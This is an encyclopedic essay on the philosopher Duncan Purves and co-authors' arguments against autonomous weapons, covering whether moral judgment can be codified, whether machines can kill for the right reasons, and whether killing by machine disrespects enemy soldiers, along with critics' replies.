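# Duncan Purves on autonomous weapons and machines acting for the right reasons

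## Whether an autonomous weapon can make moral judgments

Duncan Purves is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Florida who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, the treatment of non-human animals and the nature of harm. He wrote first about autonomous weapons and later about the algorithms police use to predict crime (University of Florida, *Duncan Purves*). He received his doctorate from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2013 and taught at the University of Wyoming and New York University before moving to Florida in 2017, according to his curriculum vitae (Purves 2019). His most frequent co-author on technology is Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo.

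In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, a philosopher of war, defended the widespread moral aversion to autonomous weapons. They objected that a machine cannot make moral judgments and cannot kill for the right reasons. Strawser had argued in 2010 that armies have an obligation to use drones, because nobody should order a soldier into lethal danger for something that a safer means would achieve as well. The three philosophers noted that a parallel argument for fully autonomous weapons is easy to construct, and they found it compelling despite their objections.

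### The weapons and the campaign against them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, which *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* quotes, has a nearly identical definition, covering any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That definition includes weapons that an operator watches and could stop.

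Purves and colleagues were writing about a weapon more advanced than any in use in 2015. The closest was the Phalanx, a close-in defensive gun on American and British warships that can run autonomously. Their imagined machine might make decisions that even its makers could not understand, but it would be competent only in one narrow domain and could not play chess or hold a conversation. They expected armies to be strongly tempted to use it because it would put fewer of their own soldiers at risk, make going to war politically easier and, in some tasks, shoot more accurately.

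Governments have since argued for years about whether to ban such weapons. In November 2026, the 128 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Most states wanted a binding agreement, but countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The decision they adopted left open whether any future measures would have legal force (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

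In 2015 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was already calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. It held that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line". In *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), the philosopher John Danaher quotes the campaign's argument that robots lack human judgment and a grasp of context, and so could not properly tell soldiers from civilians or weigh the harm of an attack against its military value.

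The best-known objection among philosophers was Robert Sparrow's, from 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a noncombatant. The commander who sent it did not pick the target. Neither did the programmers, who built it to act without them and could not foresee everything it would do. Blaming the machine seems pointless, because there is no way to punish it. Someone has died wrongfully and nobody can fairly be held responsible, which is known as a responsibility gap. Just war theory, the body of moral thought on when war may be waged and how it may be fought, requires that somebody be accountable for the killing, so Sparrow concluded that deploying such a weapon is impermissible. Purves and colleagues add that if a machine behaved admirably, there would be a "merit gap", with nobody to praise, yet this hardly troubles anyone. They suspect that either praise and blame work differently or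 people are inconsistent about how much agency they ascribe to machines.

Purves and colleagues find two faults in earlier objections to autonomous weapons. One is that these objections are contingent, because they depend on defects that engineers might fix. If the objection to an autonomous weapon is that it confuses farmers with fighters, better sensors and software would remove it. The responsibility gap objection has the same weakness, though less obviously, because if the machine never did wrong, there would be nothing to blame anyone for. Zac Cogley accepts this in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, but takes it as certain that robots will sometimes err, and concludes that a useful military robot would have to be able to interpret human blame and respond to it.

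The other fault is that the objections apply too broadly. A driverless car will sometimes kill a pedestrian, which raises the same puzzle about who is responsible, yet few people want to ban driverless cars for that reason. An objection to autonomous weapons should, if possible, identify what is special about weapons. Purves and his co-authors consider this a virtue in an argument, not a requirement, and their own attempt to achieve it rests mainly on the objection about acting for the right reasons.

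### Why judgment might resist programming

Danaher sets out their objection about moral judgment as a short argument:

(1) An AWS can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.

(2) Moral judgment is not codifiable.

(3) Therefore, an AWS cannot exercise moral judgment.

Moral judgment is codifiable if someone could write it out as a complete set of rules that anyone or anything could then apply without further judgment. The argument matters for war because, in the tradition the authors work in, those who fight should be moral agents, who can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what they do. An AWS acts without a human agent directing each attack, so the machine itself would have to meet this standard.

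Most of the support in this argument is for the claim that moral judgment is not codifiable. John McDowell defended that claim in a 1979 article on virtue, following Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. McDowell thought that however subtle the code, there would always be some case where "a mechanical application of the rules" gave what looked like the wrong answer. Suppose the designers of an AWS give it the rule that it may attack anyone who carries a rifle in a combat zone and is not surrendering. The rule would permit an attack on a boy carrying his dead father's rifle home. If the designers add an exception for children, it will also cover a child who opens fire, so they will need an exception to the exception. McDowell thought the list of rules could never be finished, and that people notice each failure by using an ability the rules do not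 capture.

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism is more radical. Dancy holds that good moral judgment does not consist in applying general principles at all, because the moral weight of a fact depends on the facts around it. The fact that a man is running towards a checkpoint may count in favour of firing on him, but if he is running from a burning car, it counts in favour of letting him through.

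For readers who doubt particularism, Purves and colleagues can also appeal to philosophers who believe in moral principles. Mill wrote that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. W. D. Ross held that several duties may conflict, and that one can only study the situation until one forms an opinion about which is most pressing. Even Brad Hooker, who defends a morality of rules, says that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and interpretation. This breadth of support is the argument's most impressive feature. Anyone who hopes to build judgment out of principles also risks a regress, because a further rule for deciding when the first rule applies would itself need applying.

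But Mill, Ross and Hooker agree only that a person needs judgment to use moral principles. It does not follow that no mechanism could exercise judgment, and for that step Purves and his co-authors turn to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising artificial intelligence. Dreyfus attacked what he called the "epistemic assumption", the idea that a computer could reproduce complex human behaviour with a system of formal rules. On his account, a computer works through a list of separate instructions, and no such list could capture the tacit know-how on which people rely.

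Purves and colleagues leave open what a machine would need, if not rules, to make moral judgments. Some philosophers say it would need conscious experience; others say practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust its principles and its reactions to particular cases until they fit together. Purves and colleagues think a programmed machine could have none of these. On consciousness, they note that only a small minority of writers, such as Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, expect us to copy a human mind on a computer, and that many philosophers of mind regard the standard counterexamples as conclusive. The number of people who hold a view is weak support for a claim about what is possible in principle, particularly when the claim has to cover every machine anyone will ever build.

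Purves and his co-authors present the objection as non-contingent. They admit that they may be mistaken about morality or about machines, but if they are right, the objection holds for all future AI and "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". A complaint about poor sensors is different, because better engineering could resolve it.

Danaher accepts the logic but doubts that it achieves much, because both claims rest on deeply uncertain metaphysics. He would not bet his life on the claim that morality cannot be codified, and he notes that sweeping claims about what AI cannot do have often been disproved. He seems right. A claim can be necessary if true and still be doubtful, and someone deciding whether to support a ban has to go by how likely it is to be true. A contingent objection backed by good evidence, such as a record of a weapon's mistakes in field trials, may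 well deserve more weight than a necessary one that many philosophers dispute.

### A machine that errs less often than a soldier

Even if no machine can make moral judgments, it might still be better to send one to fight instead of a person. Purves and colleagues respond to this challenge by distinguishing three kinds of mistake a fighter can make. An empirical mistake is a failure to detect a fact that matters, such as a white flag hidden by smoke. A practical mistake is a failure to carry out a sound decision, as when a shot comes too late or misses. A genuine moral mistake is a failure to see what the known facts give one reason to do. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people, because machines react faster and do not get tired, bored, hungry or angry.

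Danaher illustrates the case with invented numbers. A human soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow, and misreads the battlefield often enough to pick a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. An AWS has no moral judgment and just follows its program, but it picks an inappropriate target only 5% of the time. Insisting on the soldier therefore means accepting fifteen more wrongful attacks in every hundred so that a moral agent carries them out.

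On the assumption most generous to the objection, all twenty of the soldier's mistakes are empirical or practical and all five of the machine's are moral. Even then, the soldier comes out ahead only if a moral mistake is more than four times as bad as an empirical or practical one. It is hard to see why it would be, since the victims are equally dead and equally undeserving of death. The example also doesn't rely on comparing the machine with a bad soldier. Danaher points out that the critics' case is even stronger given how morally imperfect many soldiers are.

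If McDowell is right, a rule-following machine's errors will be concentrated in unusual cases that its designers did not think of. A 5% error rate measured in ordinary fighting may therefore be a poor guide to how the machine would perform in a siege, a famine or a mutiny, where a person with decent judgment would at least notice that something was wrong. The objection thus gives a serious reason for caution about early figures, but its force depends on how often strange cases arise and how badly a given machine handles them. Both can be tested, and Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that no test result could remove.

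Purves and colleagues concede much of the challenge. They do not want an absolute prohibition, and say that the reason against using an AWS could be outweighed if the machines were significantly better, morally, than human soldiers. But they maintain that a machine that merely conforms to morality still does not act for the right reasons, as just war theory requires of those who fight. This objection does not depend on the claim about codifiability, since it applies to the 5% machine whether or not that machine follows written rules.

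### Machines that learn from examples

The paper barely defends the premise that a machine can judge only if judgment can be codified. Its authors seem to have thought this obvious, since computers run programs and programs are lists of instructions. Programmers may be unable to spell out even how to follow written law. Schieman (2022), writing on machines and the laws of war, quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

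Danaher replies that this overlooks ways engineers can avoid spelling out moral principles. In machine learning, the programmer supplies a large set of sample cases and a statistical procedure, and the machine infers from these its own way of sorting new cases. He also mentions brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a human brain in silicon and so would need no moral principles as input. Brain emulation was at an early stage when he wrote, but its mere possibility would challenge a claim about every possible world.

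Danaher's point about machine learning has grown stronger with time. No engineer lists all the principles a large language model uses to answer a question about a broken promise. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its answers resemble those that people give, and the trained model can handle cases that nobody listed in advance. Its answers may not be good enough to trust with a weapon, but the model does not reach them in the way that McDowell and Dreyfus described.

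A defender of the argument might answer that a trained model is still a program, made up of numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them, which a computer carries out without any judgment of its own. This is true, but the word "codifiable" is ambiguous. In a wide sense, something is codifiable if a finite set of instructions of any sort could produce it, and in that sense it is plausible that a machine can judge only if judgment is codifiable. McDowell and Dancy made the much narrower claim that no one could state the content of good judgment in moral principles that others could then apply mechanically. A trained machine might satisfy the wide sense even if McDowell is entirely correct about the narrow one. The argument needs a single sense of "codifiable" that makes both of its premises plausible, and it is not clear that there is one.

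Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons can't be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them, and that machine learning gives only the impression of such agency. He may be right. But if a machine handles unforeseen cases as well as a thoughtful officer does and still lacks moral judgment, what it lacks can't be a rule for those cases. It must lack understanding, consciousness, or something similar. Purves and colleagues can say this, and they list consciousness among the things a machine might lack, but their argument then depends on the philosophy of mind and no longer on whether morality can be reduced to rules.

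Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, rejects this framing. According to *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to him, Heller thinks that people misuse the term "decision making" when they apply it to an AWS, and that the objection from moral judgment has to assume that the weapon decides something. If it decides nothing, it has no judgment to get wrong. The paper's answer is that machines which do not decide as humans do still deserve scrutiny, because they change the role of human decision-makers. McDowell's point about uncodifiability gives this answer some support. If the real decisions belong to the people who write and approve the program, those people have to decide in general terms, months or years ahead, about situations they have not seen, and uncodifiability would then be a problem for them.

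### If a machine could judge well

Near the end of the paper, Purves and colleagues allow the bare possibility that they are wrong and that a machine might one day match or exceed human moral judgment. They do not find this reassuring. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had argued that if we could make people morally better by technical means, we would be obligated to do so. Purves and colleagues go further and argue that if an AI were an excellent moral agent in its own right, we might have to hand over all of our moral decisions to it, in war and everywhere else.

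Anyone with a serious choice to make ought to make it well, so if a machine reliably chooses better, insisting on choosing for oneself means accepting worse treatment of other people. But some philosophers value running one's own life so highly that they think no amount of other goods could make up for losing it. Purves and his co-authors also wonder whether we should pity the machine, and recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a computer that has to solve every human problem arranges its own destruction. Danaher, who disagrees with much else in the paper, shares their unease. Still, this unease is an odd objection to autonomous weapons, because it gets stronger the better the machine chooses, and it would apply at least as strongly to an artificial judge or doctor.

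In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) soon returned to the possibility that machines might have minds. They start from the common worry that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, without which people could hardly make moral decisions. This worry applies less as machines become more robustly intelligent, but such machines may have moral standing, and then it is doubtful whether anyone may create them to do our bidding. Conscious machines built to serve in an army, for example, would be conscripts. Either way, Jenkins and Purves say, we face serious difficulties in programming machines to make moral decisions reliably. This conclusion is more cautious than their 2015 claim that programmed judgment was out of the question.

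"When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017), a chapter the two wrote with the philosopher Brian Talbot, keeps the assumption that robots are not moral agents and asks how they should then behave. According to the summary in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, it concludes that an ethics for robots should be consequentialist, meaning that only the goodness of the outcome counts. Purves had already given a talk called "Must robots be consequentialists?" in August 2015, the month the paper with Strawser came out.

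In one hypothetical case, a weapon can save five hostages only by killing a sixth, who is innocent. Many people believe that a soldier must not kill the sixth, even to save the five. But that prohibition binds agents, and if the machine is not an agent, it has no duties to break. Asking what it should do is then a little like asking what an avalanche should do, a comparison that Purves and colleagues had already drawn in a note on driverless cars. There they suggested two more precise ways of putting the same question, which were to ask which movement of the car would lead to the morally better outcome, or what its programmers should have designed it to do. In the 2017 chapter, these two questions have different answers. The weapon should save the five, because that is the better outcome, but its designers are moral agents, and it may be wrong for them to build a machine that would kill the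 sixth.

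## The argument that machines cannot kill for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues intend their second objection to hold even against a machine that judges well and fires only when a good soldier would have fired. The argument has four steps:

(1) Anyone who decides whom to kill in war ought to decide for the right reasons.

(2) An AWS decides whom to kill.

(3) An AWS does not act for any reasons, so it does not act for the right ones.

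(4) Therefore, there is a moral reason against letting an AWS decide whom to kill.

Critics have since attacked each of the first three steps.

### What it takes to act for a reason

Acting for a reason means doing something because of a consideration that one takes to count in its favour. Behaving as the consideration requires is not enough. A driver who stops at a red light only because she has dropped her phone does what the law requires, but the law is not her reason for stopping.

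Philosophers disagree about what else acting for a reason involves. Donald Davidson holds that a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause the action. For example, a soldier fires at a mortar crew because he wants to protect the village it is shelling and believes that firing will do so. Other philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard and Allan Gibbard, say that the soldier must take something, here the danger to the village, as a reason. For T. M. Scanlon, this basically means having a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason. For Mark Schroeder, the consideration must have a certain salience for the agent, so that he finds himself thinking about it.

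Purves and his co-authors think a machine cannot act for a reason on any of these accounts, so they do not need to choose between them. An AWS might fire at the same mortar crew because its software matched a heat pattern to a stored profile. The match explains the shot, much as a drop in temperature explains why a thermostat turned on the heating. But the machine neither wanted the village to be safe nor saw the danger to the villagers as a reason to do anything.

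The argument depends heavily on what beliefs and desires are. Sparrow had assumed that intelligent weapons would have them, at least in a loose sense, and the 2015 paper directly contradicts him. In 2020 Skerker, Purves and Jenkins added, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that these states probably require phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to have them. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would disagree. They hold that a belief is any state that plays the right role in taking in information and guiding behaviour, so a machine could have one without feeling anything.

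*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) proposes a weaker requirement for agency than consciousness. It counts a machine as a candidate for agency once its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanistically but can be explained by reasons the machine itself gives. The paper warns that people have often refused to see humans of another race or religion as moral agents, even though those humans plainly acted for reasons. Today's language models readily give reasons for what they do, but that does not show that they acted on those reasons. On Davidson's account, the belief and desire must have caused the action. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, says in a note that machines do have reasons for their decisions, though not human-like ones. If he means only that something explains what they do, the same is true of the thermostat.

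So the third step is plausible for the narrow weapons Purves and colleagues had in mind, but much less certain for machines in general.

### The racist and the sociopath

Purves and colleagues argue that a soldier's reasons matter even when his conduct is faultless. They imagine a racist whose country is fighting a just war of self-defence. He kills only legitimate targets and obeys the laws of war, but he kills because he hates the enemy. Most people will feel that there is something wrong with sending him to fight. Since he breaks no rule, they conclude that the problem must be his reasons.

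But a machine doesn't hate anyone, so they need a further case, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He does not treat the fact that an act would harm someone as a reason against doing it, though he is not a sadist. He kills scores of enemy soldiers, and he is good at it because the harm does not move him. Like the racist, he respects the rules of distinction and proportionality, which forbid attacks on civilians and excessive incidental harm to them. (Madock's summary has him killing indiscriminately, but the case depends on his following these rules.) They argue that anyone troubled by sending this man into battle should be just as troubled by sending an AWS.

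The unease about the sociopath is real, but it may have other sources. We may suspect that he will break the rules. Purves and his co-authors stipulate that he won't, but it is hard not to worry about prisoners guarded at night by a man with no moral feeling. We also expect human beings to care about each other, so we see his indifference as a defect, whereas we don't think worse of a torpedo for being indifferent. And unlike the machine, he has plenty of reasons for what he does, such as wanting to follow orders, and lacks only the moral ones.

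Purves and colleagues compare this unease with a case from Bernard Williams. Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen captives from execution by shooting a twentieth. Williams thought the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, was "probably right", but he objected to treating it as obvious. Similarly, one might accept that the army should send the sociopath if he is the best soldier available, and still think there is a reason not to.

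Real armies contain sociopaths because they are hard to screen out. Purves and his coauthors find this regrettable but distinguish it from a national policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to war, which is how they think of deploying autonomous weapons. They also imagine a state, hypothetically the Confederacy, whose official policy is to deploy racist soldiers. This case addresses readers who think that only policymakers' intentions matter, since here the state itself endorses the racism. But it is a poor match for autonomous weapons, because a government may buy them expecting fewer civilians to die, whereas a government that sends racists because they are racists endorses hatred. A policy of recruiting sociopaths for their accuracy would be a closer match, and it is less obvious what would be wrong with that.

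A fighter without moral feeling would at least not suffer afterwards. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz recall Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force pilot who felt immense guilt over his relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. Purves and colleagues grant that sparing people such harm is a benefit. One of them, Strawser, had written with the philosopher Michael Robillard that a society can exploit soldiers by imposing moral choices on them that they are not equipped to make. Purves and colleagues infer that society should recruit people who can handle those choices, rather than send fighters who lack moral feeling. Eatherly's guilt was terrible for him, but it also showed that he understood what he had taken part in.

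### Right intention in just war theory

To support their first step, Purves and colleagues extend just war theory's requirement of right intention to the individual soldier. Right intention is traditionally one of the conditions for going to war, so a government with a just cause still acts wrongly if it uses that cause as a pretext for conquest. Purves and colleagues cite a letter in which Augustine told Boniface, a Roman commander, to fight from necessity and with peace as his aim. Aquinas quoted Augustine with approval, and the philosopher Gregory Reichberg reads him as mainly concerned with "the inner dispositions that should guide our conduct in war". In "War and Massacre" (1972), Thomas Nagel argued that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person.

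These writers do not all support the argument equally well. In another work, Augustine said the real evils of war were such things as love of violence, cruelty and lust for power, and a machine has none of these. His letter to Boniface is more helpful, since a machine can't aim at peace either. Nagel's requirement mainly concerns the person under attack. Skerker and colleagues themselves read him that way in 2020, saying that an attack respects a man if it responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not to his ethnicity. They add that a sophisticated AWS could probably draw that distinction. Nagel's view is therefore a clearer objection to the racist soldier than to the machine.

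Dombrovszki objects that the traditional theory requires right intention only from political and military leaders. Because commanders bear responsibility for what their soldiers do, he thinks it plausible that a commander's right intention is enough. Purves and colleagues had considered the related idea that soldiers' private motives are irrelevant because they act in an official capacity. They answer that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she carries out her official duties. This is convincing about police officers, but it shows only that the intentions of people in official roles can matter, not that there must be a good intention at every point in the chain of command.

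Purves and his coauthors also restate their objection in terms of Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, on which an action has moral worth when someone performs it for the reasons that make it right. Suppose a soldier holds his fire because an enemy has surrendered, and his comrade holds fire only for fear of a court martial. Both act rightly, but the comrade's restraint has no moral worth, and neither would a machine's. Yet few people would say that the army should not have deployed the comrade. A lack of moral worth is not enough to make an act objectionable, so Purves and his coauthors need the further claim that killing, unlike most things people do, must be done for good reasons.

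They borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum that may help them. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, while giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The motive changes what kind of act it is, and perhaps the same is true of killing. Yet this example, too, contrasts a good motive with a bad one. If a delivery robot brings Mary the flowers, the robot is neither generous nor spiteful, and it is the sender who is generous.

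### Whether the weapon decides anything

Perhaps a commander can likewise kill for the right reasons by means of a machine. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard accuses Purves and colleagues by name of incoherently treating a weapon as making genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. He argues in a blog post summarising his position, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), that the weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't. If it isn't, what it does results from decisions by the people who designed and deployed it. If it is, it can guide itself by moral reasons, and people may wrong it by making it fight their wars.

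Robillard's post is mainly about the responsibility gap, but its dilemma applies equally to the right-reasons objection. If the weapon is not an agent, the reasons that matter are those of the humans, which may be good. If it is an agent, it can have good reasons of its own. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) holds that the weapon is not an agent, at least for the foreseeable future. It says such machines "inherit their goals from us" and can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes.

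Purves and his co-authors could reply that a commander who sends an AWS into a valley has reasons for attacking the enemy forces there but none for killing one particular man, whom he has never seen. The machine picked that man out, and nobody treated any fact about him as a reason to kill him. The same is true of artillery. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individual men in it, and few people think he therefore acts without the right reasons.

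Purves and colleagues' remarks on landmines raise the same difficulty. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while a hypothetical improved mine could tell soldiers from civilians and spare the civilians. They concede that at least one serious objection applies only to the improved mine, because it would choose whom to kill and would do so without the right reasons. They would weigh this objection against the improved mine's advantages, and they count its ability to spare civilians as a moral improvement.

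That is a sensible way to treat the mines, but the difference between them is hard to explain. When an ordinary mine kills a farmer, nobody treated any fact about him as a reason to kill him either. So if the objection is to killing without reasons, it applies to both mines. If the objection is to choosing without reasons, the authors have to explain how a device with no beliefs, desires or consciousness can choose at all. They might say that it chooses in the thin sense of sorting people by their features, but then it is unclear why sorting people calls for moral reasons when triggering a pressure plate does not.

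### Driverless cars

A driverless car whose brakes have failed may have to hit one pedestrian or another, and it will have no more reasons for its choice than an autonomous weapon would. Purves and colleagues hoped that their argument would still not count against such cars. Dombrovszki reports that they point to two differences: people build the cars for a peaceful purpose, to make traffic safer, and the cars rarely make lethal decisions, whereas an autonomous weapon makes them constantly because it is built to. On safety, Purves and colleagues noted that Google's cars had by then driven more than 700,000 miles without an accident, while they would have expected a human driver to have about two and a half over that distance.

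Dombrovszki denies that either difference separates the technologies. He argues that combatants are legitimate targets, so the comparison should count only accidental killings of civilians, and on that count weapons are only slightly worse. This misses the authors' point, since the racist soldier also kills only legitimate targets and they think his reasons still matter. Dombrovszki is more persuasive about purpose. An army in a just war may deploy an AWS to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner, which is also a peaceful purpose. He adds that armies want machines without moral feeling, so the likeness to a sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature". That may be so, but an army might want sociopaths for the same reason, which leaves open whether it should have them.

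Autonomous weapons would decide who dies more often than driverless cars would, but if it is objectionable for a machine to do this without having reasons, it is objectionable even when a car does it once. Purves and colleagues come close to accepting this. They say they are "not ultimately concerned" if their argument also rules out driverless cars, because any AI that could make morally serious decisions should first have to meet a high bar, and perhaps none could. This position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up much of the hope of finding an objection that applies only to weapons.

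### A reason that others can outweigh

Purves and colleagues conclude that there is a pro tanto reason against using AWS, meaning one that always carries some weight but that other reasons can outweigh. A promise to meet a friend for lunch, for example, still counts for something when one breaks it to take a stranger to hospital. They call their reason strong and say it applies wherever an AWS would make life-or-death decisions. It could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers, so Purves and colleagues do not argue for an absolute prohibition. Where nothing outweighs it, deploying the machines could be wrong all things considered. They still call the objection non-contingent, because the benefits of better engineering could outweigh the reason but never remove it.

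They do not say how much the reason weighs. It might outweigh the loss of many civilian lives, or it might only decide between a machine and a soldier who are otherwise equal. A general who accepted the whole argument would still not know whether to prefer the machine or the soldier in Danaher's example.

Some critics attack a stronger claim than this one. Madock, a philosopher at Purves's university, imagines a war fought entirely by machines in a zone without civilians, with both sides accepting the result. Nobody dies, so this war must be permissible, at least if nothing else about it is unjust. But the machines have no reasons, so he thinks the 2015 argument implies that the war is impermissible, and concludes that the argument is mistaken. This would be a good objection to an absolute prohibition. But if the claim is only that there is a reason against deploying the machines, saving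 every soldier's life would easily outweigh that reason. The reason may not even apply, since machines that only destroy other machines do not decide whether anyone lives or dies.

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper in *Res Publica*, contends that the argument is unsound. Simpson, who is also at Florida, takes it to conclude that deployment is "morally impermissible" even if the weapons make moral decisions just as good as those of humans. That is stronger than what Purves and colleagues say, but the difference is smaller than it first seems. If a machine decides exactly as well as a soldier, the quality of its decisions is no reason to prefer it, and a pro tanto reason against it could settle the matter. But other considerations might still outweigh that reason, such as the lives of the soldiers who would otherwise have to go. To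 refute the weaker claim, a critic would have to show that a machine's lack of reasons never counts against using it.

### Wrong reasons and no reasons

Garry Young's objection does bear on the weaker claim. Soldiers often fall short of the ideal and may kill out of hatred or for revenge. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) argues that it is morally better to deploy a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons than regular troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Only ideal troops would be preferable because of their reasons, and even this preference could be challenged on the ground that autonomous weapons would preserve human life. Young also considers whether a weapon's behaviour might directly express its commanders' reasons for deploying it, but he denies that this would favour sending human troops, whether regular or ideal.

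The dispute depends on how bad it is, if at all, to kill a legitimate target for no reason. Suppose a group of soldiers kills ten enemies, nine for the right reasons and one out of hatred, while a machine would have killed the same ten for no reason. If every killing in war requires the right reasons, the soldiers violate that requirement once and the machine violates it ten times. The machine then does better only if killing from hatred is more than ten times as bad as killing for no reason. But if killing a legitimate target for no reason isn't bad at all, the machine does better however rare hatred is among soldiers.

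The example of the sociopathic soldier was meant to show that killing without moral reasons is bad in itself. If it does show this, Young's argument works only if hateful killing is common or is far worse than killing without moral reasons. If the soldier makes us uneasy because we fear what he might do next, Young's argument is strong.

Purves and Jenkins later conceded much of this in the 2020 paper with Skerker. They write that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers act from evil motives in wartime, they say, a concern about wrong reasons "would compel us to welcome human replacement by AWS". Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on why soldiers kill, which is an empirical question.

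They still claimed that machines cannot act for moral reasons, but they stopped relying on the idea that soldiers must actually act for good reasons. They argued instead that whoever kills must at least be capable of doing so. A soldier who kills from hatred may have that capacity and fail to use it, but on their view an AWS lacks it.

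## Whether killing by machine violates the rights of enemy soldiers

In 2016 Robert Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons because of how they treat enemy soldiers. He started from Nagel's view that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject". A sniper who shoots a man because he is carrying a rifle for the other side at least responds to something that makes him a legitimate target. Sparrow found it profoundly disrespectful that when an autonomous weapon shoots the same man, "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether he should live or die.

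### Respect for the enemy

Jenkins and Purves quoted these lines in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and replied that accepted weapons are no different. An officer who fires a long-range missile may not know whom it will hit, and she has no relationship with the people it kills. If she can use the missile without disrespect, it is hard to see why she cannot use an AWS. Sparrow himself had acknowledged that a machine may be unable to come between the officer and her target unless it is a moral agent in its own right.

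They also thought that a machine could be the more respectful choice. If it is permissible for an army to send soldiers into a village, and an AWS would probably kill fewer civilians there, sending the AWS fits an ordinary understanding of respect. In a note to *Robots and Respect*, they set aside the worry that machines do not understand morality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Watson, which won a television quiz, had outperformed people whether or not the programs understood what they were doing.

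Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), took up the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He rejected the usual explanation that nobody can use such weapons without wrongly harming civilians, because an army can mark and fence off a minefield, and the ordinary rules of war already cover harm to civilians. He also found cruelty an inadequate explanation, because accepted weapons cause terrible suffering too. According to Skerker and colleagues, he held that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets and add to the horror of war. He wrote that using such a weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives", though he granted that only the most hardline would refuse to use one no matter how many lives were at stake.

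Skerker and his co-authors object that poison gas, starvation and napalm are cruel to their victims, whereas autonomous weapons need not be. But Sparrow had already denied that cruelty explains the category, so this objection does little to weaken his view. His evidence is the weaker part of it. He relies on surveys in which people say they dislike the idea of robots killing, because he thinks convention partly determines what counts as respect, as it does in the treatment of corpses. Richard Dean, in a paper in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), accepts that such attitudes give some reason for a policy, but a fairly weak one that other reasons often override. That seems right. People might also get used to the machines, and it would be odd for an evil in the weapon itself to fade with familiarity.

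Sparrow has since returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, which, according to its subtitle, moves from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. It probably belongs to a series that the journal Ethics & International Affairs (2026) commissioned for its fortieth volume, in which scholars revisit their own highly cited articles. The comparison with missiles is harder to sustain for whole operations, because an officer who launches one machine into a valley has at least chosen the valley, while software that ran the whole operation might make that choice too.

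### What a soldier gives up

In 2020 Jenkins and Purves, now writing with Michael Skerker, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, moved closer to Sparrow's view. They agreed that it matters whether a weapon can acknowledge the humanity of the people it kills, but thought he had not identified the reason. They looked for it in the terms on which soldiers fight each other.

Skerker and colleagues explain why killing an enemy soldier in war is not murder, as it would be in peacetime, by appealing to the moral equality of combatants. This is the view that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to attack each other and the same liability to attack. A volunteer normally has a claim-right against attack, which means that other people owe it to him not to attack him. But he has ceded that right to enemy soldiers, so an enemy sniper who shoots him as he crosses a field in uniform, with a rifle,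 does him no wrong.

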